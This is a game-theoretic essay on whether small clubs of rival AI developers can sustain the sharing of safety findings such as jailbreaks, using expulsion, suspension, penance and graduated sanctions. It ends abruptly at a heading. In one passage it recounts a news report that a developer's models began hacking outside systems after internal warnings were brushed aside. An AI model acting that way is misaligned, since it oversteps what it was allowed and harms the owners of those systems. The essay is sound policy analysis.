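# Sanctions and credible expulsion in small safety information clubs

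## What a safety information club is and why members withhold

A safety information club is a small group of rival firms that share safety findings and can keep them from outsiders. In artificial intelligence, the likely members are the few companies that train the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such an exchange, which six large developers have been trying since March 2025. Members compete for the same customers, and each knows far better than the others what it has found. Sooner or later, one of them will take more than it gives. If that member is a minor one, the others lose little by expelling it. It is harder to say whether a club of a few AI developers can punish the member it most needs.

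A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, so that it gives, for example, instructions it should refuse to give. Suppose a team at one developer discovers a jailbreak that works on its own model and, as a quick trial shows, on two rivals' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed twelve channels for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, point out that one flaw can affect many developers' systems at once, yet the organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default. If the team tells the club, the rivals can fix their models before an attacker finds the same jailbreak. The rivals and their users get nearly all of that benefit, because the team's own firm could start its repair as soon as the team found the flaw, whether or not it told anyone else.

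When developers don't share the problems they find, each has to discover them separately, possibly by suffering them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that failures and attacks discovered by one organisation often stay unknown to the others until they recur. Their agenda draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities they considered. This is expert judgement, partly from people who work on the problem, rather than a count of repeated failures.

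### What a member pays when it shares

The most obvious reason to withhold is that sharing can give up a competitive advantage. A rival that receives the jailbreak report saves the testing time it would have needed to find the flaw. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, note that a company can even have reason to keep a defence to itself because it expects to gain customers if a competitor is attacked. Reporting a dangerous capability seen in testing gives away more than reporting a jailbreak. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, its rivals learn what to test for and how good the model is.

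Members may also withhold information because of legal exposure, since a written account of how a model failed may later be produced in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this problem in cyber insurance, where firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and sees no reason to think AI will be immune. That is an extrapolation from another industry, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had a similar worry and suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for firms that disclose in good faith. Members may also fear antitrust law, which limits what competitors may arrange among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action can deter AI companies from working together on safety, even where the fear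 has little basis.

The harm from embarrassment is harder to estimate. Naghizadeh and Liu cite studies that found companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. Those announcements were public, and a confidential report to a handful of rivals should not move a share price unless it leaks. But those rivals have the most to gain from knowing about the failure, and their sales staff could mention it to customers they share.

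An invented example shows how these costs discourage members from sharing. Five developers each make one finding a month. A finding is worth 3 to every other developer that hears of it and costs its finder 5 to disclose, counting everything from staff time to lost sales. If all five share, each receives 12, pays 5 and ends up 7 ahead. A member that withholds its finding while the other four share keeps the full 12. Withholding leaves a member 5 better off whatever the others do, but if all five withhold, each gains nothing. Taking the benefit of a joint effort without bearing a share of its cost is called free-riding. The example has the same structure as the simplest one in Naghizadeh and Liu, who model firms deciding whether to tell one another about security breaches. When the firms in their model face the choice only once, none of them shares.

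That result assumes that disclosure hurts a firm more than the resulting goodwill helps it. Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge earlier work by Gal-Or and Ghose in which customers reward firms for sharing, and one firm's sharing can then encourage another's. Developers do share some information in practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Still, the pessimistic assumption looks about right for a confidential club, because customers can see that a developer has joined but not whether it contributes. A member can therefore get most of the goodwill by joining and sharing little.

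A better reason to share is that an accident at one developer may hurt all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to argue that one AI firm's carelessness could devastate every firm's business, so firms need some way to police each other or share information. On this view, a developer that warns a rival is partly protecting itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three racing labs and assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to win. Even so, each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. This explains part of the racing, and the contest for commercial leadership explains the rest. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, that contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full-speed development carries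 a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. Gan's labs choose how fast to develop but not what to disclose, so the percentages do not carry over to a club. By the same reasoning, though, a developer has some selfish reason to warn its rivals, but a weaker one than the warning's total benefit would justify.

### How information differs from fish or water

Much of what researchers know about how small groups police themselves comes from studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Punishment is harder when the shared resource is information.

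A safety finding is non-rival, because ten firms can use a jailbreak report as easily as two can. A fish, by contrast, is rival, since no other boat can catch it once one boat has landed it. A safety finding is also excludable, at least for a while, because the club can leave a firm off the distribution list. Economists call goods that are both non-rival and excludable club goods, a category James Buchanan introduced in 1965. The usual examples are places such as swimming pools, but unlike safety findings, pools get crowded, so turning people away benefits those who stay.

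When a fishing village bars a cheat, the remaining boats can catch what the cheat would have taken, which makes up for some of the burden of punishing him. Expelling a developer from a safety information club has no similar benefit, because the other members don't get more jailbreak reports when one fewer firm reads them. They gain some commercial advantage by no longer helping a competitor, but they lose whatever it was still contributing and leave a major developer exposed to flaws they could have warned it about. If an accident at one firm damages the whole industry, the expulsion also raises their own risk.

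An excluded developer can also get some of the information elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability found today may not matter in a few months, because models and the ways companies deploy them change so quickly. An excluded developer therefore often loses a head start of weeks or months, which can matter a great deal during an attack but very little otherwise.

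The other difference is that withholding is harder to detect. Overfishing leaves fewer fish, and a farmer who takes water out of turn leaves a neighbour's field dry, but a developer that hides a jailbreak it discovered looks the same from outside as one that discovered nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that monitoring in such an agreement is inevitably imperfect, because the agreement is meant to get firms to reveal private information that others cannot verify. Partial withholding is probably the hardest kind to catch. A member might report a jailbreak on time and in the right format but leave out the detail others would need to reproduce it.

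Some withheld findings surface later. An attacker may use the flaw in public, an employee may talk, or an outside researcher who told two developers may notice that neither told a third. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI owed those warnings to its rivals, but it illustrates the delay, since the public learned of them from a newspaper months later. A club that relied on such discoveries would usually punish old offences, and it would sometimes suspect a member that had honestly missed the flaw.

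### Monitoring, sanctions and credible threats

Monitoring, which is any means of finding out who withholds, is one of three tools a club can use to get members to contribute. An outside assessor can rate the quality of members' reports, or the members can compare their suspicions about one another. Naghizadeh and Liu analyse both arrangements. The other two tools depend on monitoring, because a club that cannot tell withholding from bad luck will punish the wrong firms or nobody.

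Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included them among the design principles she drew from long-lasting shared fisheries and forests. An information club might begin with a private word, go on to a formal warning, and later give the offender less detailed information. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop favoured tiered disclosure, with broad lessons for many readers and detailed scenarios for a few trusted bodies. A club that already used tiers could move an offender down one.

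Exclusion is the most severe sanction. It includes suspension, a temporary loss of the club's information or of a vote in it, and expulsion, removal with no promised return. Gekker and colleagues suggest a milder measure similar to suspension, tying the benefits of access to reporting requirements, which is a standard approach in other sectors. A member that stopped reporting would lose those benefits.

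These penalties are useful mainly as threats, since a club would much rather have a member contribute for fear of expulsion than expel anyone. A threat has this effect only if it is credible, meaning that those who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. For example, parents may sincerely threaten to cancel a holiday that the whole family has been looking forward to, but once the child misbehaves, cancelling it would punish the parents too. Most children realize this, which makes the threat less credible.

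Expelling a major AI developer has the same difficulty. Before anyone has withheld anything, every member can readily vote for a rule that withholding means expulsion. Suppose the largest developer then shares only half of what it finds. That half may still be worth more to the other members than everything they tell one another. They would lose it by expelling the developer, so they are tempted to accept an apology instead. The developer can foresee this, so the rule will do little to stop it from withholding the other half.

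How strongly a member is tempted to withhold depends partly on what the club would lose by expelling it. In frontier AI the loss could be large because, as Gekker and colleagues note, a small number of developers hold much of the most security-critical knowledge. A club of five or six members would have no obvious replacement for one it expelled. The remaining members would also stop hearing about failures in what may be the most capable models anywhere, which are the failures they are likely to encounter next.

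What the departing member loses matters just as much. A developer with the biggest testing teams will find many flaws on its own, so the member whose contributions the club most needs may lose the least from expulsion. It may also be able to replace some of what it lost. Felstead describes pairs of labs collaborating directly, including by testing each other's models, and an expelled developer could try to arrange this with a friendly member of the club. But even a large developer is not fully self-sufficient. Felstead argues for such joint testing partly because every lab has its own blind spots, and a large developer with many users has a lot to lose from a flaw that a smaller rival found first.

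If regulators, insurers or big customers treated membership as a sign of safety, a developer that left or was expelled would lose more than information. The newest government-backed commitment in the United States does not help a club in this way. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties.

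There is little direct evidence on how AI clubs handle any of this. Nobody has publicly reported an expulsion from one, formal sharing is less than two years old, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works between members. Most of the evidence therefore comes from game theory, laboratory experiments and other groups with the same problem, including fishing communities, cartels, nuclear operators and internet security programmes. The rest comes from competition law and the AI clubs' published rules.

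## When a few rivals can keep one another contributing

Firms that would share nothing if they dealt only once may share if they expect to deal every month, because each then has a membership to lose. Whether the threat of losing it is enough depends mostly on how much members care about later months and how often the club notices withholding. The arithmetic is simplest when members are equal. Real AI developers are far from equal, but if expulsion could not keep equal members sharing, there would be little point in asking whether it works on a dominant one.

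Suppose a club has four members, and each can contribute one finding a month. A member that contributes loses 3 points, and each of the other three gains 2. If all four contribute, each gains 6 and loses 3, ending up 3 ahead. If one member withholds while the others contribute, it ends up 6 ahead and the others end up 1 ahead. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. As with the five developers earlier, a member does better by withholding if they play only once, because it avoids losing 3 points whatever the others do.

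Now suppose the game repeats every month with no fixed end, and the club permanently expels any member it catches withholding. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a member puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the club catches a member withholding in a given month. The cost of contributing is c = 3, and a member receives B = 6 when all the others contribute. An expelled member gets 0 from then on.

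A member that withholds for one month saves c. With probability q it loses its membership, which would have brought it B − c in every later month. That stream is worth δ(B − c)/(1 − δ) today, so the threat deters if

c ≤ qδ(B − c)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ c / (c + q(B − c)).

The condition is the same for a member that plans to withhold every month until the club catches it. If detection is certain (q = 1), δ must be at least 3/6, or 0.5. If the club catches a withholder only one month in four (q = 0.25), δ must be at least 3/3.75, or 0.8. Weak monitoring postpones the punishment, so at q = 0.25 a persistent withholder lasts four months on average and collects 6 in each. The club can't compensate with a harsher penalty because it is already using its harshest.

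Ordinary impatience is unlikely to push δ below 0.8 a month. A firm that discounts money at 10 percent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.992, and the threat would work on it even if the club caught fewer than one withholder in a hundred each month. The bigger worry is that δ also has to cover the chance that the club will dissolve or its findings will stop mattering within the month. In frontier AI, that chance could be much larger than any interest rate.

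The formula overstates how well the threat of expulsion works, since an expelled developer would still pick up some findings from social media or a friendly member. If those findings were worth 1.5 a month, the developer would lose 1.5 a month instead of 3, and the two thresholds would rise to 0.67 and 0.89.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that anyone contributes, either. If every member expects the others to withhold, each does best by withholding too, however patient they all are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar problem in a game where two AI firms choose how fast to develop and a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of risk, all-out racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for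 a fixed time before deploying them, because a firm that starts racing builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The firms in this game choose speed, not disclosure, but slow detection probably helps a withholder in much the same way.

### Sharing under unreliable monitoring

The formula leaves out false accusations, but Naghizadeh and Liu include them in their model of firms sharing security information. Each of N identical firms gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L when it discloses (G is 2 and L is 3 in the example above). A firm either discloses everything or conceals something, and its spending on security is fixed. After each round, an outside monitor, such as a government body or a research group, publishes a verdict on every firm. The monitor catches a concealing firm with probability α, above one half, and wrongly accuses an honest one with probability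 ε, below one half.

Sufficiently patient firms can then sustain nearly full disclosure, even though they act on verdicts they know to be unreliable. Three or more firms can do this without a monitor if they tell one another whom they suspect. A firm's payoff never depends on what it reports about others, so no firm gains by lying.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Naghizadeh and Liu prove only that some level of patience is enough. They don't calculate that level or how it changes with α and ε, and they also assume that monitoring costs nothing.

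In their worked example with two firms, a verdict against only one of them moves some future benefit from the suspect to the other firm. With equal firms, the amount simplifies to L/(α − ε). If L is 3, α is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the suspect loses about 3.5. If α drops to 0.55, it loses 6. Penalties must therefore be larger when the monitor is less accurate, and honest firms sometimes incur them.

### What changes when the club is small

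Expelling one member reduces a club's monthly value to each remaining member from 3 to 1 in a club of four, and from 27 to 25 in a club of sixteen. The loss is 2 in both cases, the value of one colleague's findings, but that is two thirds of the small club's value and only 7 percent of the large club's.

The smaller club that remains is also harder to sustain. The table gives the lowest δ at which the threat of expulsion deters, using the same costs and values as before.

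| Members | Each receives (B) | Payoff when all contribute | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 30 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Suppose detection is certain and δ is 0.6. Four members can keep one another contributing, but if they expel one, the remaining three need a δ of 0.75, so sharing stops and each gets 0. A member that understands this has little reason to believe the threat of expulsion.

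Groups can in principle solve this problem by punishing leniency. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, study a group in which each extra cooperating member makes the others better off, so expelling someone usually hurts those who remain. Any player can expel another for one round, and players also expel anyone who fails to expel an offender. Leniency benefits the whole group a little, but only the lenient player bears the penalty, so each player prefers to punish. The logic is sound, but it seems hard to apply to a club of four AI developers, where punishing the lenient could mean expelling most of the members. The members could also agree to leave the original offence unpunished.

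The usual argument for small groups is that they are easier to monitor. Four developers can follow one another's launches closely, and they would notice if one that used to report every month stopped. In the example, though, this advantage would have to be very large to matter, because members of a club of sixteen need no more patience than members of a club of four even if the larger club's detection probability is about one-ninth as high (0.028 instead of 0.25).

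That comparison overstates the advantage of large clubs, because it assumes the sixteenth firm's findings are worth as much as the fourth's. Naghizadeh and Liu consider a variant in which firms' disclosures overlap, so each additional one is worth less. If overlap cut the value of the fifteen other members' findings from 30 to 10, the small club would need detection only a little over twice as good.

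A larger club detects more withholding but also produces more false suspicions. Suppose that each month, each member has an independent 25 percent chance of noticing that another has withheld, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an honest one. In a club of four, at least one of a withholder's three colleagues notices 58 percent of the time. In a club of sixteen, that rises to 99 percent, but the chance that at least one colleague wrongly suspects a given honest member also rises, from 14 to 54 percent. A large club would therefore have to wait until several members shared a suspicion before acting on it. Frontier AI doesn't have sixteen comparable developers, so a club there has to work with small numbers.

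### Punishing members that did nothing wrong

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can police itself when its evidence of cheating is poor. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up. Each can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price may fall because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a set trigger, they will all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

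In equilibrium no firm cheats. Every price war follows from weak demand, and all the firms know this. They fight anyway, because each would have a reason to overproduce if low prices went unpunished. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, which sets off a ten-week price war about once a year.

When members of a safety information club report little in a month, someone may have withheld a finding, or there may have been little to find. A low price is similarly ambiguous in Green and Porter's cartel model. Members of that cartel had to punish everyone because they couldn't single out a suspect, whereas a club can suspend one member. Deterring dishonest members will still mean punishing some honest ones, so the size of the penalty matters.

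Go back to the club of four, with δ at 0.95 and q at 0.25, and let the club wrongly accuse an honest member in 5 percent of months. If every accusation led to permanent expulsion, the club would expel its first innocent member after about five months on average. With no mistakes, membership would be worth 60 to an honest member, counting all future months at their discounted value. Mistaken expulsions would cut this to about 31. A nine-month suspension would also deter withholding, and it would leave membership worth about 44. (These figures ignore what a member loses while its colleagues are out.)

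In this example, a suspension must last at least nine months to work, so even the shortest effective one is not trivial. A member must lose at least c/(q − ε) from an accusation, which is 15 here. This expression has the same form as the shift in Naghizadeh and Liu's two-firm case. Permanent expulsion takes away about twice that amount, and the extra loss adds no deterrence but hurts members the club accused by mistake.

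There is also a good argument for harsh penalties. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post on later work about cartels, quotes a 1992 passage by Pearce, who warns against making punishments milder while triggering them on a wider range of evidence. The wider that range, the worse the punishment separates good conduct from bad. In the club example, suppose the members act only on strong evidence, such as an internal document showing that a firm knew of a flaw. They might catch 10 percent of withholders a month and wrongly accuse only 0.5 percent of honest members. The penalty would have to be about twice as large, but an honest member would lose an average of only 0.16 a month to mistaken penalties, compared with at least 0.75 under the looser standard.

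So the case for mild penalties holds only when the evidence is weak. Green and Porter mention a version of this for cartels, which could make a price war longer the further the price had fallen. A safety club will usually have only weak evidence, at least at first.

### Why a member may not report an offence

The discussion so far assumes that the club knows who withheld information. Often only one other member will know, and that member has to decide whether to tell the rest. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that permanent exclusion can give that member a reason to keep quiet.

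The simplest case has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who work together in pairs that meet at random times. At each meeting both partners choose how much effort to put in, and the third person sees neither the meeting nor the effort. People can conceal a past meeting but can't invent one. If everyone had to reveal everything, permanent ostracism would support twice the effort a pair could sustain on its own, because anyone who cheated one partner would lose both.

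But suppose Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol before she has heard about it. If Bob tells her, they both drop Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain only the lower effort of an isolated pair. If Bob says nothing, Carol still believes all three are on good terms and puts in the higher effort, and Bob can take advantage of her. Ali and Miller prove that Bob will prefer to stay silent and exploit Carol whenever the group is trying to sustain more effort than separate pairs could. Permanent ostracism therefore does no better than having no group punishment, whatever the group's size. Rewarding Bob for reporting can help, but only up to a limit.

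If Ann will eventually return, Bob has a future with her to protect, and cheating Carol would only make him wait for forgiveness too. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism works better than permanent ostracism if r < 2λ(n − 3), where r is the discount rate, λ is how often each pair meets and n is the size of the group. If four members meet monthly, almost any firm is patient enough to satisfy this condition. It can never hold for three members, so for them Ali and Miller use a different scheme, in which offenders work for nothing before they return.

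The model is closer to a private exchange between two members than to a finding sent to all members at once. Felstead describes such exchanges, in which two labs test each other's models and outsiders don't learn what either one held back. A developer that feels cheated in one might well say nothing. In the wider club, it might stay silent for the simpler reason that a report could get the offender expelled and cut the developer's own payoff from 3 a month to 1.

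Ali and Miller's result depends on meetings being secret. If everyone knows when two partners met, and the partners can prove what happened, then silence about a known meeting looks like guilt, and permanent ostracism works again. A club could get some of this benefit with little effort by keeping a dated register of exchanges between members. The register wouldn't help if members could verify only the dates, because both partners would prefer to claim that all went well.

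### Starting small and escalating

Ali and Miller's reason for letting offenders back applies whether or not penalties rise with each offence, so graduated sanctions need a separate justification. That justification is weaker than their popularity suggests. If members differ only in the mistakes they make, escalation adds almost nothing. In the club of four, a two-month suspension for the first offence and permanent expulsion for the second would deter withholding, but membership would be worth about 44 to an honest member, the same as with a nine-month suspension for every offence. Only a warning for the first offence would fall just short of deterring anyone.

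The case improves if members differ and the club does not know which of them are habitual withholders. If one member in five is, and the rates of detection and error are the same as before, a single accusation makes it 56 percent likely that the accused is a habitual withholder, so a club that expelled on the first accusation would be wrong almost half the time. Accusations in two successive months raise the likelihood to 86 percent, and a third month raises it to 97 percent.

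Van der Made (2019), in *Graduated Punishments in Public Good Games*, analyses a setting close to this one. A planner monitors members of a group imperfectly, punishing is costly, and each member knows its own cost of contributing while the planner does not. Graduated punishment can be best because a first penalty makes the penalty for the next offence heavier, and because members with high costs may reveal themselves by offending early. If the first effect is strong enough, the planner should only warn first-time offenders. Shavell and Polinsky (1996), in *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence*, add that the prospect of a record that increases later penalties also helps deter the first offence.

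Other models do not always support escalating penalties. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, reviews the economic literature and finds that it has struggled to explain why nearly everyone uses them. In the standard theory, a penalty that matches the harm deters well enough whatever the offender's record, and in several models the best penalties fall with repetition. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, distinguish four cases according to what offenders gain. In one it may be best to punish repeat offenders more severely, in another less severely, and in the other two the penalty should stay the same. *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* finds that even when people may offend by accident, rising penalties are best only if the gain from offending is large.

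In Miceli's own model, escalating penalties can make sense because some offenders cannot be deterred and punishing anyone is costly. A low first penalty lets some early offences pass but saves the cost of punishing people whom no penalty would have stopped. This is worthwhile if the saving exceeds the harm that deterrable offenders do in the meantime. Punishment does seem costly for a safety club, because each exclusion deprives it of findings. It is less clear that the harm would be small enough. Letting a member off with a warning for hiding a minor jailbreak does little harm. But if the member hid a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, the first offence could do more damage than all the later ones the warning was meant to prevent. Penalties that depend only on the number of offences would handle that case badly, which is a good reason to make them depend on seriousness as well.

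### When the race is about to end

This works only if the members expect the club to continue. If they knew that it would close in December, none of them would have a reason to contribute that month, since no punishment could follow. Because everyone would withhold in December whatever happened in November, they would have no reason to contribute in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

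Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found a solution to this problem. In their game, a player would rather be in the group than outside it even when nobody cooperates. The group can therefore threaten to exclude a cheat from the final round, and the threat is easy to carry out because the others lose nothing by excluding the cheat then. The threat keeps players cooperating until just before the end, provided that a player loses more from a round outside the group than they gain from a round of cheating. The club of four can't rely on this threat, because membership is worth 0 when nobody contributes, the same as expulsion.

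An uncertain end is less destructive. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in a race that stops after a hidden number of rounds, so they never know whether a round is the last. For the club, an uncertain end lowers δ without making it zero. Suppose members would have a δ of 0.99 if the club were sure to continue. If the club catches 25 percent of withholders a month (q = 0.25), the threat of expulsion still deters withholding as long as members put the chance of the race ending in any given month below about 19 percent, which means they expect it to last at least another five months or so. If the club catches only 5 percent a month, that limit falls to under 4 percent, and members need to expect more than two years. A club that detects withholding slowly would therefore lose the ability to deter it long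 before the race ended.

The cost of contributing may also rise as the end approaches. If it rose from 3 to 5, the threshold at q = 0.25 would go from 0.8 to 0.95. A large final prize could raise the cost this way, because a finding that helps a rival catch up then threatens much more than a month's sales. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-player version of the race. When both players always develop safely, each can expect 59 points, of which 50 are its half of the final prize by the paper's formulas. With a prize that large, even a small loss of position can outweigh everything a player earns along the way.

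In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster also ends the game, but a higher risk of disaster favours restraint because the firms' own conduct determines the risk. An end that members can't influence only weakens the threat of expulsion, but if withholding information makes a catastrophe more likely, members have some reason to share even late in the race.

A club could restore Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's final threat by making membership valuable for reasons besides the findings. If a regulator or a large customer treated members better than outsiders, a developer would still have something to lose from expulsion in the last month, when nobody was sharing findings.

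## Whether a club can credibly expel a member it depends on

If the club of four equals expels one member, each of the others loses two thirds of what the club was worth to them. The loss is larger if the expelled member is indispensable, meaning that the others would gain little or nothing from the club without that member's contributions.

Take a club with one large developer, A, and three small ones. If A contributes everything it finds in a month, its findings are worth 6 to each small member and cost A 1 to disclose. Each small member's findings are worth 1 to every other member, including A, and cost 2.5 to disclose. When all four contribute in full, a small member gets 6 from A and 2 from the other small members and pays 2.5, so it ends up 5.5 ahead. A gets 3, pays 1 and ends up 2 ahead. Without A, a small member that kept sharing would get 2 and pay 2.5, so the three would stop sharing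 and get 0. (The numbers are invented. Small members that could keep a useful exchange going on their own would be in a stronger position.)

If A shares nothing, the others can expel it and lose only the chance that it will start sharing again. But A has no reason to withhold everything. If it shares only some of its findings, worth x to each small member, each of them gets x + 2 − 2.5, or x − 0.5, which is better than nothing if x is above 0.5. A can therefore cut its contribution from 6 to just above 0.5, about a twelfth of what it finds, and the others will still do better by keeping it. If A's costs fall in proportion, it saves about 0.9 a month, and each small member loses nearly 5.5.

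The cutback also makes the small members harder to discipline. Under the formula for equal members, if detection is certain and A contributes in full, the threat of expulsion deters a small member whose δ is at least 0.31. If A's contribution drops to 0.6, membership is worth only 0.1 a month to a small member, and the threshold rises to 0.96. In practice, A would have to contribute somewhat more than 0.5 to keep the others sharing with it.

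If A were expelled, it would lose 2 a month and each of the others would lose 5.5. The threat could still deter A if A believed it, because withholding everything gains A only 1 a month. With certain detection, a δ of one third would be enough. But it would be hard to convince A that the others would each give up 5.5 a month to take 2 away from it.

### Why the members would take A back

Game theorists usually call a threat credible if no single player would want to back out while the others carry it out. The threat to expel A for good is credible in this sense, because once everyone has stopped sharing, nobody gains by starting again alone.

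Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the test is too easy to pass when players can talk. After someone cheats, another player can propose that they overlook it and carry on as before, and the players will probably agree if everyone gains. Agreeing to drop a punishment after the offence is called renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it allows is worse for every player than another situation it allows. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same definition. Expelling A fails this stricter test because it leaves everyone with 0, whereas the same rules give the small members 5.5 each and A 2 when nobody has cheated.

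The chance to renegotiate after someone cheats can stop players from cooperating in the first place. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006), a set of lecture notes, shows this with a game that two players play twice. In the first round they can earn 4 each, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second round they can settle on 3 each or 1 each, and neither would gain by departing from either outcome alone. If they agree to settle on 1 each after any cheating, a cheat gets 5 + 1 instead of 4 + 3, so both stay honest. But if they can talk before the second round, they will choose 3 each whatever happened in the first. A cheat then gets 5 + 3, so the agreement to earn 4 each fails.

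The small members might realize that pardoning A once will teach it to withhold again. They should then stop expecting 5.5 a month after a pardon and might expect closer to 0.1. That is still more than the 0 they would get by expelling A for good, so their lower expectations do not make the threat of expulsion any more credible.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen reach a more hopeful conclusion, and open their paper with a parable that shows why. A tribe hunts together, and each hunter's share of meat grows with the number of hunters. The elders decree that anyone who avoids the hunt must be expelled. One man, Uurguu, stays home anyway and points out that everyone will eat better if they forgive him, but the tribe expels him at once.

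Members lose nothing by voting to expel someone in their model, and a single vote is enough to do it. One lenient hunter could not save Uurguu from the others' votes, and would be expelled next. The same reasoning applies to A if exclusion lasts one month. A small member that refused to vote against A could not prevent A's exclusion, and the others would exclude that member the following month, when A was back and membership was worth 5.5 again.

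Each small member would therefore vote to expel A if it expected the others to do so. But if the three spoke first, they could agree not to vote, and each would be 5.5 better off. Uurguu was proposing such an agreement, and in Farrell and Maskin's framework the tribe would have accepted it. Their framework seems closer to the truth for a safety information club, because its members are a few firms that joined to talk to one another and could agree in one call. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that a little pleasure in punishing wrongdoers can be enough to make members punish them, but they claim this only where the punisher loses little by it.

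### Making A earn its way back

A threat can survive renegotiation if the punishers would rather carry it out than forgive. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that if two players are patient enough, such punishments can support any outcome that ordinary threats can. The offender does penance by contributing for a time and getting nothing back, then returns to full membership.

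Farrell and Maskin turned this idea into a general test for two-player games. A punishment must leave the offender worse off than cooperation would, however the offender responds, and the other player at least as well off. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a mistake in one step of their proof, but the result stands. The test is hard to pass when one side gains little from cooperating. In Farrell and Maskin's models of two colluding firms, the smaller share of the joint profit must exceed a ninth if the firms choose quantities and about 32 percent if they choose prices. A firm with a smaller share than that has so little to lose that any punishment harsh enough to deter it would also hurt the firm imposing it. A gets only 11 percent of the club's total gain, but penance can take its payoff below zero.

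Suppose the club catches A withholding in May. In June A contributes in full and the three small members contribute nothing. From July all four contribute again. These are the monthly payoffs in each situation:

| Situation | Each small member | A |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute in full | 5.5 | 2 |
| A withholds everything and the others share | −0.5 | 3 |
| The club has expelled A | 0 | 0 |
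| Penance, and the three share nothing | 6 | −1 |
| Penance, and the three share only with one another | 5.5 | −1 |

Each small member gets 6 in June if the punishment goes ahead and 5.5 if they forgive A, so they prefer to punish. Each saves the 2.5 it would have spent on disclosure and loses only the 2 it would have received from the other two.

A has to decide whether to put up with this. If it accepts, it loses 1 in June and gets 2 in every later month, which is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. If it refuses for ever, it gets 0. If it refuses for a month and then gives in, it merely postpones the same total. A therefore accepts if

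−1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, or 2δ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

The same threshold applies in May, when A decides whether to withhold. Withholding everything raises A's payoff by 1 that month and lowers its June payoff by 3, from 2 to −1. The threat deters A if 3δ is at least 1.

Penance works less well among equals. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) applies it to environmental treaties between N equal countries. A country that breaks the treaty must contribute alone for one round. Each of the others then gets the benefit of one contribution, but they would get the full benefit of cooperation immediately if they forgave the offender. They will insist on the punishment only if N is no larger than (b + c)/d, where c is the cost of contributing, b is what one more contribution adds to the payoff of a country that isn't contributing, and d is what it adds for a country that is. If b and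 d are 3 and c is 4, the limit is two countries. The limit rises to 150 if b and d are 1 and c is 149, but full cooperation then leaves each country only 1 better off than no cooperation. Penance can therefore hold a large group together only if its members gain little from cooperating.

The club of four equals is too large, because each punisher would get 2 under penance and 3 under forgiveness. The club with A passes because most of what the small members receive comes from A anyway. The three equals could also cut off the offender while they go on sharing with one another, and each would then get 3, the same as under forgiveness. Barrett's countries lack this option, since no country can keep another from enjoying a cleaner atmosphere.

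### Where penance could break down

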